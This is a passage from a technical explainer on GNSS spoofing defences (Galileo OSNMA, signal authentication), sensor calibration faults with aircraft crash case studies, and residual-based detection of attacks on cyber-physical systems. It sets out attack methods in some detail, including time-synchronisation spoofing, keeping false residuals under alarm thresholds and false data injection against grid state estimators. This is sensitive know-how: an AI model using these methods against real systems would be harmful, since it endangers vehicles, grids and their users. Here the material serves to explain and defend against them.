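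OSNMA therefore uses a method called TESLA. It protects messages with short MACs and publishes each key shortly afterwards, when it is too late to use that key for a forgery. The operator prepares the keys in advance with a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Starting from a random key K_N, the operator computes each key from the one that follows it:

K_i = Hash(K_{i+1})

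The last result is the root key, K_0. Galileo then discloses the keys in reverse order, starting with K_1. Anyone who receives K_5 can hash it five times and check that the result is K_0, but cannot work out K_6.

Galileo signs the root key to prove its origin. The receiver verifies the signature with Galileo's public key and can check a new public key against a value that the receiver's owner installed once. According to Simon, that value should last more than ten years. The stored keys and value are not secret, so the receiver only has to prevent anyone from replacing them.

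The tag is the MAC shortened to 40 bits. It covers the navigation data, the identity of the satellite and the time, so a tag for one satellite or one half-minute does not fit another. An attacker who guesses a tag has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right. A normal authentication takes three half-minutes:

| Starting at | The satellite sends | The receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Navigation data | Stores the data |
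| 12:00:30 | The tag for that data | Stores the tag |
| 12:01:00 | The key for that tag | Hashes the key back to one it trusts, recomputes the tag and compares |

Some satellites do not transmit OSNMA data. Other satellites transmit authentication tags for them, and the service is designed to authenticate at least four satellites for every user.

The clock check closes an obvious gap. By 12:01:30 the key is public, and anyone can use it to compute a valid tag for false data. But the receiver expects that tag in the half-minute that began at 12:00:30, so the forged signal has to carry a time about a minute in the past. The receiver compares the time in the signal, t_GST, with its own reference time, t_LRT, and continues only if

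|t_LRT − t_GST| < B

where B is the largest difference it allows, typically 30 seconds. For receivers with poor clocks, Galileo also sends tags whose keys it discloses five minutes later. These tolerate clock errors of up to 300 seconds, but the receiver has to wait longer for the result.

The European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that, in field tests in Norway, receivers using OSNMA, Galileo's message authentication service, could tell genuine navigation messages from maliciously altered ones. Many existing receivers need only new software to use it. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph with OSNMA, which makes it harder for drivers to falsify their routes and rest periods. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service neither prevents spoofing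 nor protects against jamming. If false signals drown out the genuine ones, a receiver that rejects the false signals cannot determine its position.

### When the reference time is false

The clock check compares the signal's time with the receiver's reference time, and both can be wrong. If an attacker sets the reference time back by two days, a forged signal with a timestamp from two days ago passes the check. Galileo has already published all the keys for that day, so the attacker can compute valid tags without breaking any cryptography.

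In the 2026 version of *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether two commercial receivers and two open-source software receivers would accept old recordings of Galileo signals. The receivers took their reference time from sources the researchers could falsify, such as an attached computer or network time servers without strong authentication. When the reference time was correct, recordings more than 30 seconds old failed the authentication check. After the researchers changed the reference time, one commercial receiver authenticated signals that were 150 seconds old and the other accepted signals more than two days old.

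The team then forged signals for places it chose. A commercial receiver authenticated them and computed positions that matched the targets, with altitudes within 8 metres. Forging two Galileo frequencies at once also deceived the two software receivers, one of which computed the position while the other checked the authentication. Receivers that compare frequencies are therefore also vulnerable if the forged signals are consistent with each other.

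The attacker needs a transmitter near the victim and access to the time source, and can only imitate times in the past. In the controlled experiments, forgery succeeded consistently at distances of up to 4 metres, and Wang and colleagues expect stronger equipment to reach further. Machines that get the time over an ordinary internet connection are the most exposed, because an attacker may be able to falsify the time remotely.

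Most of the remedies concern the receiver. It can use an authenticated version of the Network Time Protocol, accept time settings only from authorised senders, compare several time sources and reject large backward jumps in time. If it has no trustworthy time source, Wang and colleagues recommend switching OSNMA off so that the receiver does not label positions authentic without grounds.

A receiver can also rely on its own internal clock, which an attacker on the network cannot reach. It then has to correct the clock before the accumulated error exceeds B, after about

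N = B / e

days, where e is the clock's error per day. With a limit of 15 seconds and a clock that drifts by half a second a day, this gives 30 days. A smaller B leaves less room for old signals but requires more frequent corrections or a better clock.

Wang and colleagues also propose that Galileo use separate keys for different regions. All its satellites now disclose the same key at the same time, so a forger who receives it anywhere can use it to forge signals for any place on Earth. Regional keys would limit the forger to the region where the key applies.

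### Authenticating the arrival time

Even with a perfect clock, OSNMA authenticates only the navigation data. The pseudorange comes from the arrival time of the spreading code, which is public and carries no tag. An attacker who relays a genuine message but delays the code by one microsecond adds 300 metres to that satellite's pseudorange, and the tag remains valid. The clock check misses this delay because it tolerates delays of many seconds. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which signals rebroadcast within 30 seconds deceived an OSNMA receiver.

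Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) addresses this by encrypting the spreading code of another Galileo signal, E6-C, so an attacker who doesn't know the code cannot generate it in advance. Ordinary receivers don't know the code either, but *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026) explains how they can still use it. Before a journey, the receiver downloads short sections of the code, which Galileo has encrypted again with OSNMA keys that it has not yet disclosed. During the journey, the receiver records a few tens of milliseconds of the E6-C signal. When Galileo discloses the key, the receiver decrypts the matching section and searches for it in the recording. If it finds the section, it can measure the signal's arrival time to obtain a pseudorange, which it combines with authenticated navigation data to compute a position. The receiver can repeat the check every 30 seconds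 and needs no secret key of its own.

Fernandez-Hernandez describes the pseudorange as authentic "under some assumptions". One weakness is live rebroadcasting, because a delayed copy of the encrypted signal still contains the right code. The project's test receiver therefore also looks for signs of replay. Between checks, the machine must rely on its other sensors or on unauthenticated signals.

Galileo has permanently encrypted the signal on two satellites since December 2025, too few to compute a position. In *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, the European GNSS Service Centre expected encryption to cover almost the whole constellation within 2026, and Fernandez-Hernandez puts the start of the service in early 2027. Second-generation Galileo satellites will authenticate ranges on all relevant frequencies, according to ESA.

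GPS is further behind. Its best-known proposal, Chimera, would authenticate the orbit data and the range together. Chimera would replace small parts of the spreading code with secret pieces that a receiver can check only after the system publishes a key. *NAVIGATION TECHNOLOGY SATELLITE*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists Chimera among the experiments for NTS-3, a test satellite with a planned one-year mission. The satellite launched on 12 August 2025, according to AFLCMC's *AFRL's NTS-3 Vanguard Set for Launch Aboard ULA Vulcan Rocket* (2025).

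Despite an experiment on one satellite, the US Department of Transportation was still developing requirements and a strategy for civil GPS authentication in April 2026, according to *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026). One option is to authenticate data and ranges on the newer civil signals, and the other is to authenticate the existing navigation data through a separate channel. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, was still helping to develop the technical plan (FAA, 2026).

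The first option depends on satellites and ground systems that are behind schedule. Mediate lists only the oldest civil signal, L1 C/A, as fully operational, and none of the next-generation GPS IIIF satellites was in orbit. That same month, the Space Force cancelled OCX, its long-delayed new ground control system, as RNT Foundation's *OCX Cancelled* (2026) reports. Simon says OSNMA will eventually authenticate L1 C/A navigation data as well, so European tags may reach GPS users first.

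### Checks inside the receiver

A receiver can look for spoofing without help from the satellites, for example by monitoring signal power. Genuine signals are weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so they hardly affect the automatic gain control, the circuit that turns amplification down when more power arrives. A sudden drop in gain means something strong is transmitting nearby. The cause is probably jamming if the satellite signals disappear into the noise at the same time, but it may be spoofing if they stay clear. Wang and colleagues cite a subtler method in which the spoofer aligns its signals with the genuine ones and raises their power gradually, so there is no sudden change. The receiver can then search for the genuine signals underneath the false ones, a check that Fernandez-Hernandez lists for the SAS test receiver.

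Direction is harder to imitate. Genuine signals come from all over the sky, while a typical spoofer imitates every satellite from one antenna. With two antennas a distance d apart, a signal of wavelength λ that arrives at an angle θ to the line between them reaches one antenna later than the other. The resulting phase difference is

Δφ = 360° × (d cos θ)/λ

A receiver with two antennas can check for spoofing by comparing each signal's phase at one antenna with its phase at the other. The main GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 cm. If the antennas are 9.5 cm apart, a satellite at 60 degrees from the line through them gives a phase difference of 90 degrees, and one at 120 degrees gives −90. A spoofer with one antenna gives the same difference for every satellite. This check also detects a simple rebroadcaster, whose signals carry valid authentication tags. It is weaker against several coordinated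 transmitters in different places, which Raymaker and colleagues cite from earlier research.

An array of antennas can also suppress signals from the direction of a jammer or spoofer by combining the antennas' outputs so that those signals cancel. Parkinson (2025), in *Assuring PNT for Humanity*, called for the United States to lift all restrictions on such antennas, especially to speed up their use in aircraft. Hansen and Skalski report that the government has since removed the technology from its list of controlled munitions and that ready-made products are available for some users. The arrays are still larger than the single antenna in a small drone.

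A machine can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, which a radio transmitter cannot influence. If the satellite position jumps 5 km while the accelerometers register steady movement, a residual test can reject the jump. The check weakens with time because small accelerometer errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at² after time t, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A machine with this error that has relied on its motion sensors through ten minutes of jamming therefore cannot use them to detect a false position one kilometre away when the signals return.

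## Calibration errors and sensor faults

The accelerometer error that grows to 1,800 metres in ten minutes needs no attacker. Every sensor leaves the factory slightly wrong, and heat, vibration and age then change the error. One equation describes most of these faults:

y = (1 + s)x + b + n

A scale error is proportional to the quantity being measured. For example, a car that computes its speed from the rotation of its wheels will measure about 20.2 metres per second at a true speed of 20 if its tyres have lost 1% of their radius. A bias is the same at every value, as in a gyroscope that reports 0.1 degrees per second while the machine stands still. Noise varies randomly from one reading to the next and averages to zero. Drift is a slow change in the scale error or the bias.

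Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If independent readings each have 10 centimetres of noise, the average of 100 has about 1 centimetre, but a 10-centimetre bias stays at 10 centimetres however many readings are averaged.

Stuck sensors, spikes, dropouts and wrong timestamps don't fit the equation. A stuck sensor keeps repeating one value, which can look like an unusually steady measurement. Genuine readings nearly always contain some noise, so a long run of identical numbers is suspicious unless the sensor has a coarse resolution. A spike is a single wild reading. Taking the median of the last five readings removes it but adds a short delay. In a dropout, no reading arrives, and the danger is that the software keeps using the last one. A reading with a wrong timestamp has the correct value but is recorded for the wrong time.

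### Three calibrations

Intrinsic calibration covers the sensor itself and supplies s and b, or, for a camera, the focal length and image centre. Extrinsic calibration gives the sensor's position and angle on the machine. Temporal calibration relates its clock to those of the other sensors. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a research dataset of driving recordings, needed all three. It kept the factory values for the cameras' optics, calibrated the lidars' positions relative to the cameras and motion sensors, and modified the drivers so that each device stamped its data with hardware time.

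A small error in a sensor's angle causes a larger position error the farther away an object is. If a lidar points 0.5 degrees too far left or right (a yaw error), an object 60 metres away appears 60 × sin 0.5° = 0.52 metres from its true place. At 100 metres, an error of 2 degrees shifts a vehicle's apparent position by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) notes that a car on a motorway may then mistake a vehicle ahead of it for one in the next lane, or brake for one that is only driving alongside.

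A clock error displaces objects in proportion to the vehicle's speed. At 20 metres per second, a camera image stamped 50 milliseconds late puts objects one metre out of place, while in a parked car the same offset has no effect. In a bend, a clock error looks like a mounting error. A car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by one degree in 50 milliseconds, so the late-stamped image seems to come from a camera mounted one degree off. Changing the mounting angle to compensate would hide the error in that bend but create one on the next straight.

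Errors inside a sensor can also look like errors in its position. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, warn that software which adjusts only a sensor's position may respond to a wrong focal length by changing the estimated position of a camera that has not moved.

### References and targets

To find s and b, a technician exposes the sensor to at least two known values. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.4 °C at a true 0 °C and 101.4 °C at a true 100 °C. The first reading gives b = 0.4, and the second then gives s = 0.01. From then on the software computes the temperature as (y − b)/(1 + s).

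The reference also needs calibration. A workshop compares its reference thermometer with a more accurate one at a laboratory, and the laboratory has compared that thermometer with a national standard. A measurement is traceable if documents record every comparison in this chain and its uncertainty. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the reference has an uncertainty of 0.03 °C and the comparison adds 0.04 °C, the calibration has an uncertainty of 0.05 °C.

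Factories and workshops calibrate the angle between a car's lidar and its camera with targets, which are boards of known size that both sensors can detect. They use targets because no laboratory keeps a standard for that angle in a particular car. *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (Li, Gou et al., 2025) describes an automated version of the procedure for production lines and after-sales service, in which the lidar finds the boards by shape alone.

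In checkerboard calibration, software calculates the board's position and tilt from the camera image and the known size of the squares. The lidar registers dark squares as weaker echoes and light squares as stronger ones. The software then searches for the lidar position and angle at which the two patterns coincide.

A calibration can be wrong even when the lidar points line up with the camera image. In *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built six identical aluminium rigs, machined to about 0.1 millimetres, so that they knew where each lidar sat relative to its camera. Checkerboard calibration put the lidars an average of 7.57 millimetres from their true positions. The lidars' beams left at slightly different vertical angles from those in the manufacturer's tables, and the software had compensated by shifting the estimated position. When the team estimated the beam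 angles as well, the average error fell to 3.04 millimetres, but the lidar points moved by only about one pixel in the camera image, so someone checking the calibration against the image would hardly have noticed the difference.

Another common test misses such errors. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* (2026) had no true lidar positions for its real recordings, so it calibrated one lidar to each of two cameras, computed the cameras' relative position from the two results, and compared that with a direct camera-to-camera calibration. An error that both lidar results share cancels out in this computation. Lee and colleagues' correction changed the estimated lidar position by a median of 6.5 millimetres and the test result by 0.003.

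An error of a few millimetres makes no difference to a car. The team also examined one lidar each of two other models. The Hesai QT128 needed corrections of less than 0.1 degrees, but the RoboSense Airy needed corrections of 1.1 to 1.7 degrees, which amount to more than half a metre in height at 30 metres.

### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). In its official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) traces part of the cause to a sensor with a constant bias of 21 degrees.

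The sensor was a vane that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Too large an angle makes the aircraft stall. Speed and altitude warnings had appeared on the captain's display on 26 October, and when they came back, technicians in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on 28 October (Medcom.id). The replacement was a repaired unit from Xtra Aerospace (Bellamy, 2019). An earlier repair had left it miscalibrated, and the repair shop had not noticed.

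The test after installation should have caught the error. When investigators repeated it with a misaligned sensor, the readings were out of tolerance and the equipment displayed "sensor invalid", FlightGlobal reports. The engineer in Denpasar offered photographs as proof of a satisfactory test, but they showed a different aircraft. The inquiry could not determine the results of the original test or establish with certainty that it had been done properly.

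The 737 MAX had a control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so the bias in that sensor caused it to push the nose down. Boeing had also failed to correctly enable an alert for disagreement between the sensors, according to the report's list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. With that alert, an earlier crew could have reported the mismatch and maintenance staff would have known where to look.

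Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates once instead of repeatedly, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed this fault at once, because working sensors would not differ by 21 degrees. A better calibration procedure would have prevented the fault, but only the changes to MCAS protect against a sensor that fails after passing its calibration test.

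### Finding drift in service

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults as typically permanent. They develop gradually through ageing and vibration, or suddenly through a shock or a repair. *MambaFusion* (2026), which presents a system that detects objects with cameras and lidar, treats 0.5 degrees as a realistic drift for vehicles on the road. With its cameras rotated by that much, the system retained 98.1% of its detection score, or 96.7% without the module that realigns the data.

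That test rotated only the cameras, and a misaligned lidar can do more harm. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp compared four other detectors under a 3-degree misalignment between lidar and camera. The detectors lost much of their performance when the lidar had moved but little when the camera had, because they take an object's position mainly from the lidar.

Software that compares a camera with a lidar can't determine which has moved, because the relative error is the same either way. Many online calibration methods always correct the lidar. If the camera has slipped, they change the lidar's correct calibration to match the camera, which leaves both sensors miscalibrated relative to the car.

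FlowCalib avoids this by checking the lidar against the car's own motion. When a car drives straight ahead, a stationary object should approach along a straight line parallel to the car's path. With a yaw error of one degree, the object also seems to slide sideways, by about 35 centimetres for every 20 metres driven. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise such patterns in recorded drives to which they had added artificial errors.

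| True state of the lidar | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Aligned (within 0.4°) | 74% |
| Off by 0.5° to 1° | 80% |
| Off by 1° to 2° | 80% |
| Off by 2° to 5° | 90% |
| Off in pitch only (up or down) | 25% |

Pitch errors are hard to find because they shift all objects up or down in much the same way. The false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using the method. If 10 cars in 1,000 had a misaligned lidar, one check of each car would yield about 9 correct alarms and 259 false ones. Combining many checks would help if the false alarms were random, but it would help less if certain streets or sensors repeatedly caused them. The researchers also removed moving objects from the data using human-made labels, which a car on the road doesn't have.

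Correcting a misalignment is harder than detecting one. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested a classical method that shifts and rotates the lidar data until jumps in distance line up with edges in the camera image. When the initial error was small, averaging 1.25 degrees, the single-image version increased it to 6.24 degrees. Leaves, shadows and road texture also produce edges, and the method often found a wrong alignment that matched them better than the correct one did. On a second dataset, it started from the correct calibration and moved 8 to 10 degrees away in more than 90% of scenes.

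Using 20 images at once reduced large angular errors by 2.5 degrees but increased the position error by 18 centimetres. Ma and Yan then fed the corrections to a program that computes a vehicle's path from its camera and lidar. The path was off by 7.46 metres with no correction and 20.47 metres with every correction applied. The true calibration would have reduced the error to 4.52 metres. They also looked for a rule that would accept only trustworthy corrections, but no rule that accepted any corrections was safe enough. The final system therefore rejected them all and performed exactly like the uncorrected one.

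This is one family of methods, and learned versions did better on large errors. The errors were also artificial, as in most such studies. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026), for example, starts from a target-board calibration and disturbs it by up to 5 degrees and half a metre. On this evidence, a car that detects possible drift should report it and schedule a check against a target before it rewrites its own calibration.

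### When recalibration builds in the error

On 23 February 2008, a US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed on take-off in Guam after maintenance crews recalibrated its pressure sensors. The aircraft calculates its airspeed and angle of attack from 24 of these sensors. Moisture had got into three of them, and their readings differed from those of the other 21 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*). The head of the investigation told Stars and Stripes that crews recalibrate whenever the 24 readings differ. In this case, they did so without first switching on the heaters that dry the sensors. The recalibration made the readings consistent, so the computers detected no fault.

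A correction made for a wet sensor causes errors once the sensor dries. In one Air Force crash, the flight computers calculated a wrong airspeed and a negative angle of attack on take-off, and they pitched the nose up by 30 degrees without a command from the pilots, according to the Air Force release in StrategyPage's *Military Photo* (2008). Both pilots ejected. AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008) puts the loss at $1.4 billion and cites the investigation's view that wider knowledge of the technique for drying the sensors would probably have prevented the crash.

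An attacker can exploit the same mechanism on purpose. Take a simplified drone that corrects its barometer with satellite height, as PX4 does. Each second, the software computes the difference r between satellite height and corrected barometer height, and adds a small share g of it to the stored correction b̂:

b̂ₖ₊₁ = b̂ₖ + g·rₖ

With g = 0.01, the software removes 1% of the difference each second, which is fast enough to follow the weather. Now a spoofer raises the satellite height by δ = 1 millimetre per second. The difference grows until the correction keeps pace with the spoofer, and it settles at

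r = δ/g = 0.1 metres

After an hour of spoofing, the satellite height is 3.6 metres too high, and the barometer, which nobody has touched, reads 3.5 metres too high. The difference never reaches the half-metre needed to trigger the alarm, so comparing the two sensors does not reveal the error. When the spoofing stops, the genuine satellite height looks wrong compared with the barometer reading.

A residual that stays on one side of zero is a clue, but real drift, which the correction is meant to follow, produces the same pattern. Engineers can instead limit how far a correction may move from the last calibration against a physical reference. This works well for mounting angles, since a bracket doesn't bend by three degrees in an hour. It works poorly for a barometer, because the 3.5 metres correspond to less than half a hectopascal, an ordinary change in the weather. For a barometer, the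 software should stop updating the correction whenever the satellite receiver shows signs of interference, and return to the last correction learned before those signs appeared. The B-2 would have needed a different safeguard, a check that the sensors were dry before anyone adjusted them.

### Cameras that can't see

A perfectly calibrated camera can deliver 30 new images a second while fog or low sun hides the road. This produces no stuck values or dropouts, so the software has to estimate from the images how much is still visible.

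Tesla's driver-assistance system "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) relies on cameras alone and has a degradation detection system that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether it does this well enough. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents.

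Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect the impaired view, or gave no warning, until immediately before impact. The system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla improved the detection system after a pedestrian's death, but its own analysis suggested that the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

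In the latest reported step, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-item information request on 2 July 2026, which Tesla had to answer by 12 August or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek article, says NHTSA wants the material behind an internal Tesla document about the benefits of radar. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and has not yet established a defect.

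Radar would keep working in most fog and glare, but the warning would still be necessary because a car that loses its cameras can no longer read signs or traffic lights.

### Calibration files as safety data

Calibration usually produces a small file of numbers. Changing the lidar's yaw angle in that file by 0.5 degrees, whether deliberately or by mistake, shifts the measured position of every object 60 metres away by about half a metre, and it requires no access to the sensor itself. The file therefore needs the same protection that manufacturers give to the control program, including restricted write access, a second person's approval of each change and a history of every version.

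Each calibration file is specific to one sensor. Lee and colleagues swapped the lidars of two rigs and tested each lidar with both corrections. One lidar had a position error of 1.85 millimetres with no correction, 1.24 with its own, and 8.69 with the correction for the lidar it replaced. A technician who replaces a sensor but leaves the old file in place can therefore make the new sensor less accurate than it would be with no correction. The file should include the sensor's serial number, and the machine should check it against the installed sensor at every start and not operate autonomously if they differ.

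The calibration record should also include the date, place, reference, temperature and software used, together with the raw readings. In Denpasar, a record that tied the test values to the aircraft and the sensor would have shown either a 21-degree error or a missing test, and no one could have substituted photographs of another aircraft for it.

A digital signature lets the machine reject a forged or altered calibration file, and a version counter lets it reject an outdated one unless an authorised technician has deliberately restored it. Corrections that the machine learns while operating should be limited in size and stored in a separate file, so that maintenance staff can delete them and return to the last calibration checked against a physical reference.

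## Checking measurements against a model of the machine

A signed calibration file does not stop a spoofer from feeding a sensor a false signal, or an intruder on the network from replacing the sensor's readings. The state estimator provides a further check by predicting each measurement, and the residual r is the difference between the measured and predicted values. Noise keeps residuals from being zero almost all the time, so engineers must decide how large a residual has to be to count as evidence of a fault or an attack.

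### Testing one residual at a time

Take a drone whose height residuals average zero in normal flight, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. The chi-squared test computes

z = r²/σ²

and raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold α. With several sensors, r becomes a list of residuals and the formula becomes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where the matrix Σ holds the normal variation of each residual and the extent to which they vary together. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to set α for a chosen false-alarm rate if the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve.

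For one sensor and a false-alarm rate of 1%, α is 6.63, so the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 2.58σ, or about 1.29 metres. At ten independent checks a second, this rate produces about 360 false alarms an hour. Raising the limit to 2.10 metres reduces this to one an hour, and raising it to 2.78 metres reduces it to one in 1,000 hours.

Real noise often has more large values than the Gaussian bell curve predicts. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* that assuming Gaussian noise can therefore make the actual false-alarm rate much higher than the designed one. They set the threshold with a generalised form of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any noise with a given mean and spread. In the inequality's simplest form, at most 1/k² of the residuals lie k or more standard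 deviations from the mean. To guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate this way, the drone's limit must be 10σ, or 5 metres, which lets an attacker introduce an error almost four times as large as the Gaussian limit allows without raising an alarm. Engineers can also set the limit from recorded errors, as Raymaker and colleagues did with their 5 km limit for ships.

### Adding up small residuals

A spoofer who keeps each residual just below the limit never triggers the single test. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches small errors that persist:

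S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + |r_k| − b)

At each check k, the monitor adds the size of the residual to a running sum S and subtracts a fixed allowance b. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets S to zero. The allowance must be larger than the average size of a normal residual, which is 0.40 metres for the drone, or S would climb to τ even without a fault. If b is too large, it cancels the errors that the test should catch.

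Suppose b is 0.6 metres and τ is 3 metres. In normal flight the sum loses 0.2 metres per check on average and stays near zero. If something shifts the residuals by a constant 1 metre, the sum gains about 0.4 metres per check and, at ten checks a second, passes the threshold in less than a second. The table compares the two tests at this rate for Gaussian noise.

| Test | False alarms | Average time to catch a 1 m shift | Largest constant residual that never triggers an alarm |
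|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual, limit 1.29 m | 360 an hour | 0.4 s | 1.29 m |
| Single residual, limit 2.10 m | 1 an hour | 7 s | 2.10 m |
| Single residual, limit 2.78 m | 1 in 1,000 hours | 9 min | 2.78 m |
| Cumulative sum | Roughly 1 every 2 hours | Under 1 s | 0.60 m |

The cumulative sum is harder to tune because no simple formula gives τ for a desired false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths compute τ numerically for a version that adds up z instead of |r|. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) covers a compromise, the windowed chi-squared test, which adds up z over a fixed number of recent checks.

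*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares single and cumulative tests in a room-sized water-treatment plant. One stage keeps the water's pH near 7 by starting an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stopping it when the pH falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. The team modelled how the pH responds to the pump and set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 0.01.

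In one attack, the team sent the controller a falsely high pH reading, so the pump kept running. Both tests detected this. In another, the pump kept running after the controller commanded it to stop, but reported that it had stopped, and only the cumulative test raised an alarm. The monitor could detect the false report because it predicted the pH from the controller's commands, and the water kept getting more acidic when the model predicted that it would not.

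The team also used simulations and network data from a working industrial system with more than 100 controllers. Across the three settings, cumulative tests limited the damage from undetected attacks better than single tests with the same level of false alarms. Most earlier research had used single tests. False sensor values were easier to hide than false actions by pumps and other actuators.

### How far an undetected attacker can go

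Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector and can always stay below its threshold. What matters then is how much damage the attacker can do without an alarm. In a simple estimator with one state, the error e that the attack adds to the estimate changes at each check as follows:

e_{k+1} = F·e_k − L·r_k

Here F is the share of an old error that remains after one step, and L is the share of each residual that the estimator uses to correct its estimate. The attacker holds r at the largest value that causes no alarm, which pushes the estimate in the same direction at every check.

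A drone that estimates its height by adding up its movements has an F of 1, because its motion model carries old errors forward in full. With L = 0.1, an attacker who holds the residual at just under 2.10 metres shifts the estimate by 0.21 metres per check, or 126 metres in a minute. Under the cumulative test, the attacker can sustain a residual of only 0.60 metres, which shifts the estimate by 36 metres in a minute, still enough to crash the drone.

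In a process with an F of 0.9, old errors fade and the shift levels off at L·r/(1 − F). For the same L, this gives 2.10 metres under the single test and 0.60 under the cumulative one. The same detector can therefore protect a tank that slowly returns to room temperature much better than it protects a drone. Murguia and Ruths derive this kind of limit for systems with many states, assuming the worst case, where the attacker knows the whole system and controls all its sensors.

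An attacker can do more by setting off some alarms than by avoiding them all. Operators expect some false alarms, and *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that an attack can imitate their normal rate. A false reading that will set off an alarm anyway can be as large as the attacker likes. The attack depends on operators dismissing each alarm as noise.

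*Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) calculates how much the alarm rate should vary by chance and treats a rate outside that range as evidence of an attack. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate should produce about ten alarms in 1,000 checks, so an attacker who suppresses every alarm is also detectable. The check misses an attacker who reproduces the expected rate. The method also looks for patterns in the signs of the residuals, such as a long run on one side of zero.

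### False data that fit the model

False readings can also leave the residual unchanged. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011; a longer version of a 2009 conference paper) proves this for the estimators that grid operators use to work out the network's state from meter readings.

Let z now stand for the list of all meter readings. The readings depend on the state x through a matrix H, plus noise, and the estimator finds the state that fits them best:

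x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The attacker picks any error c for the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to leave c unchanged. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. Any test that uses only this residual, including a cumulative one, gives the same result as before the attack.

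Two water tanks show the same effect. Their gauges read 10 and 6 metres, and a third gauge measures the difference in level as 4 metres. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 11, the three no longer agree. If the attacker also changes the third to 5, they agree again, and the estimate of the first tank's level is 1 metre too high.

The delay in rebroadcast satellite signals hides in the same way, as an error in the receiver's clock.

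The attacker needs to know H, which in a power grid depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines. Liu and colleagues note that maintenance and breakdowns often change the layout, and that normally only the power companies' control centres have the current version. However, an attacker may try to learn H from intercepted measurements, the approach studied in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020).

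The attacker must also control enough meters. If there are m meters and n unknown states, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out a hidden attack. For the tanks, any two of the three gauges are enough. Far fewer can be enough in a large grid, where each state affects only the meters near it. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten of them was usually enough to shift one chosen state by a chosen amount.

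These figures come from a simplified linear model, the DC model, which Liu and colleagues say becomes inaccurate for large grids, so an attack based on it may have only limited effect there. Many meters are also behind locked doors, and experienced operators might notice a problem that the software does not detect.

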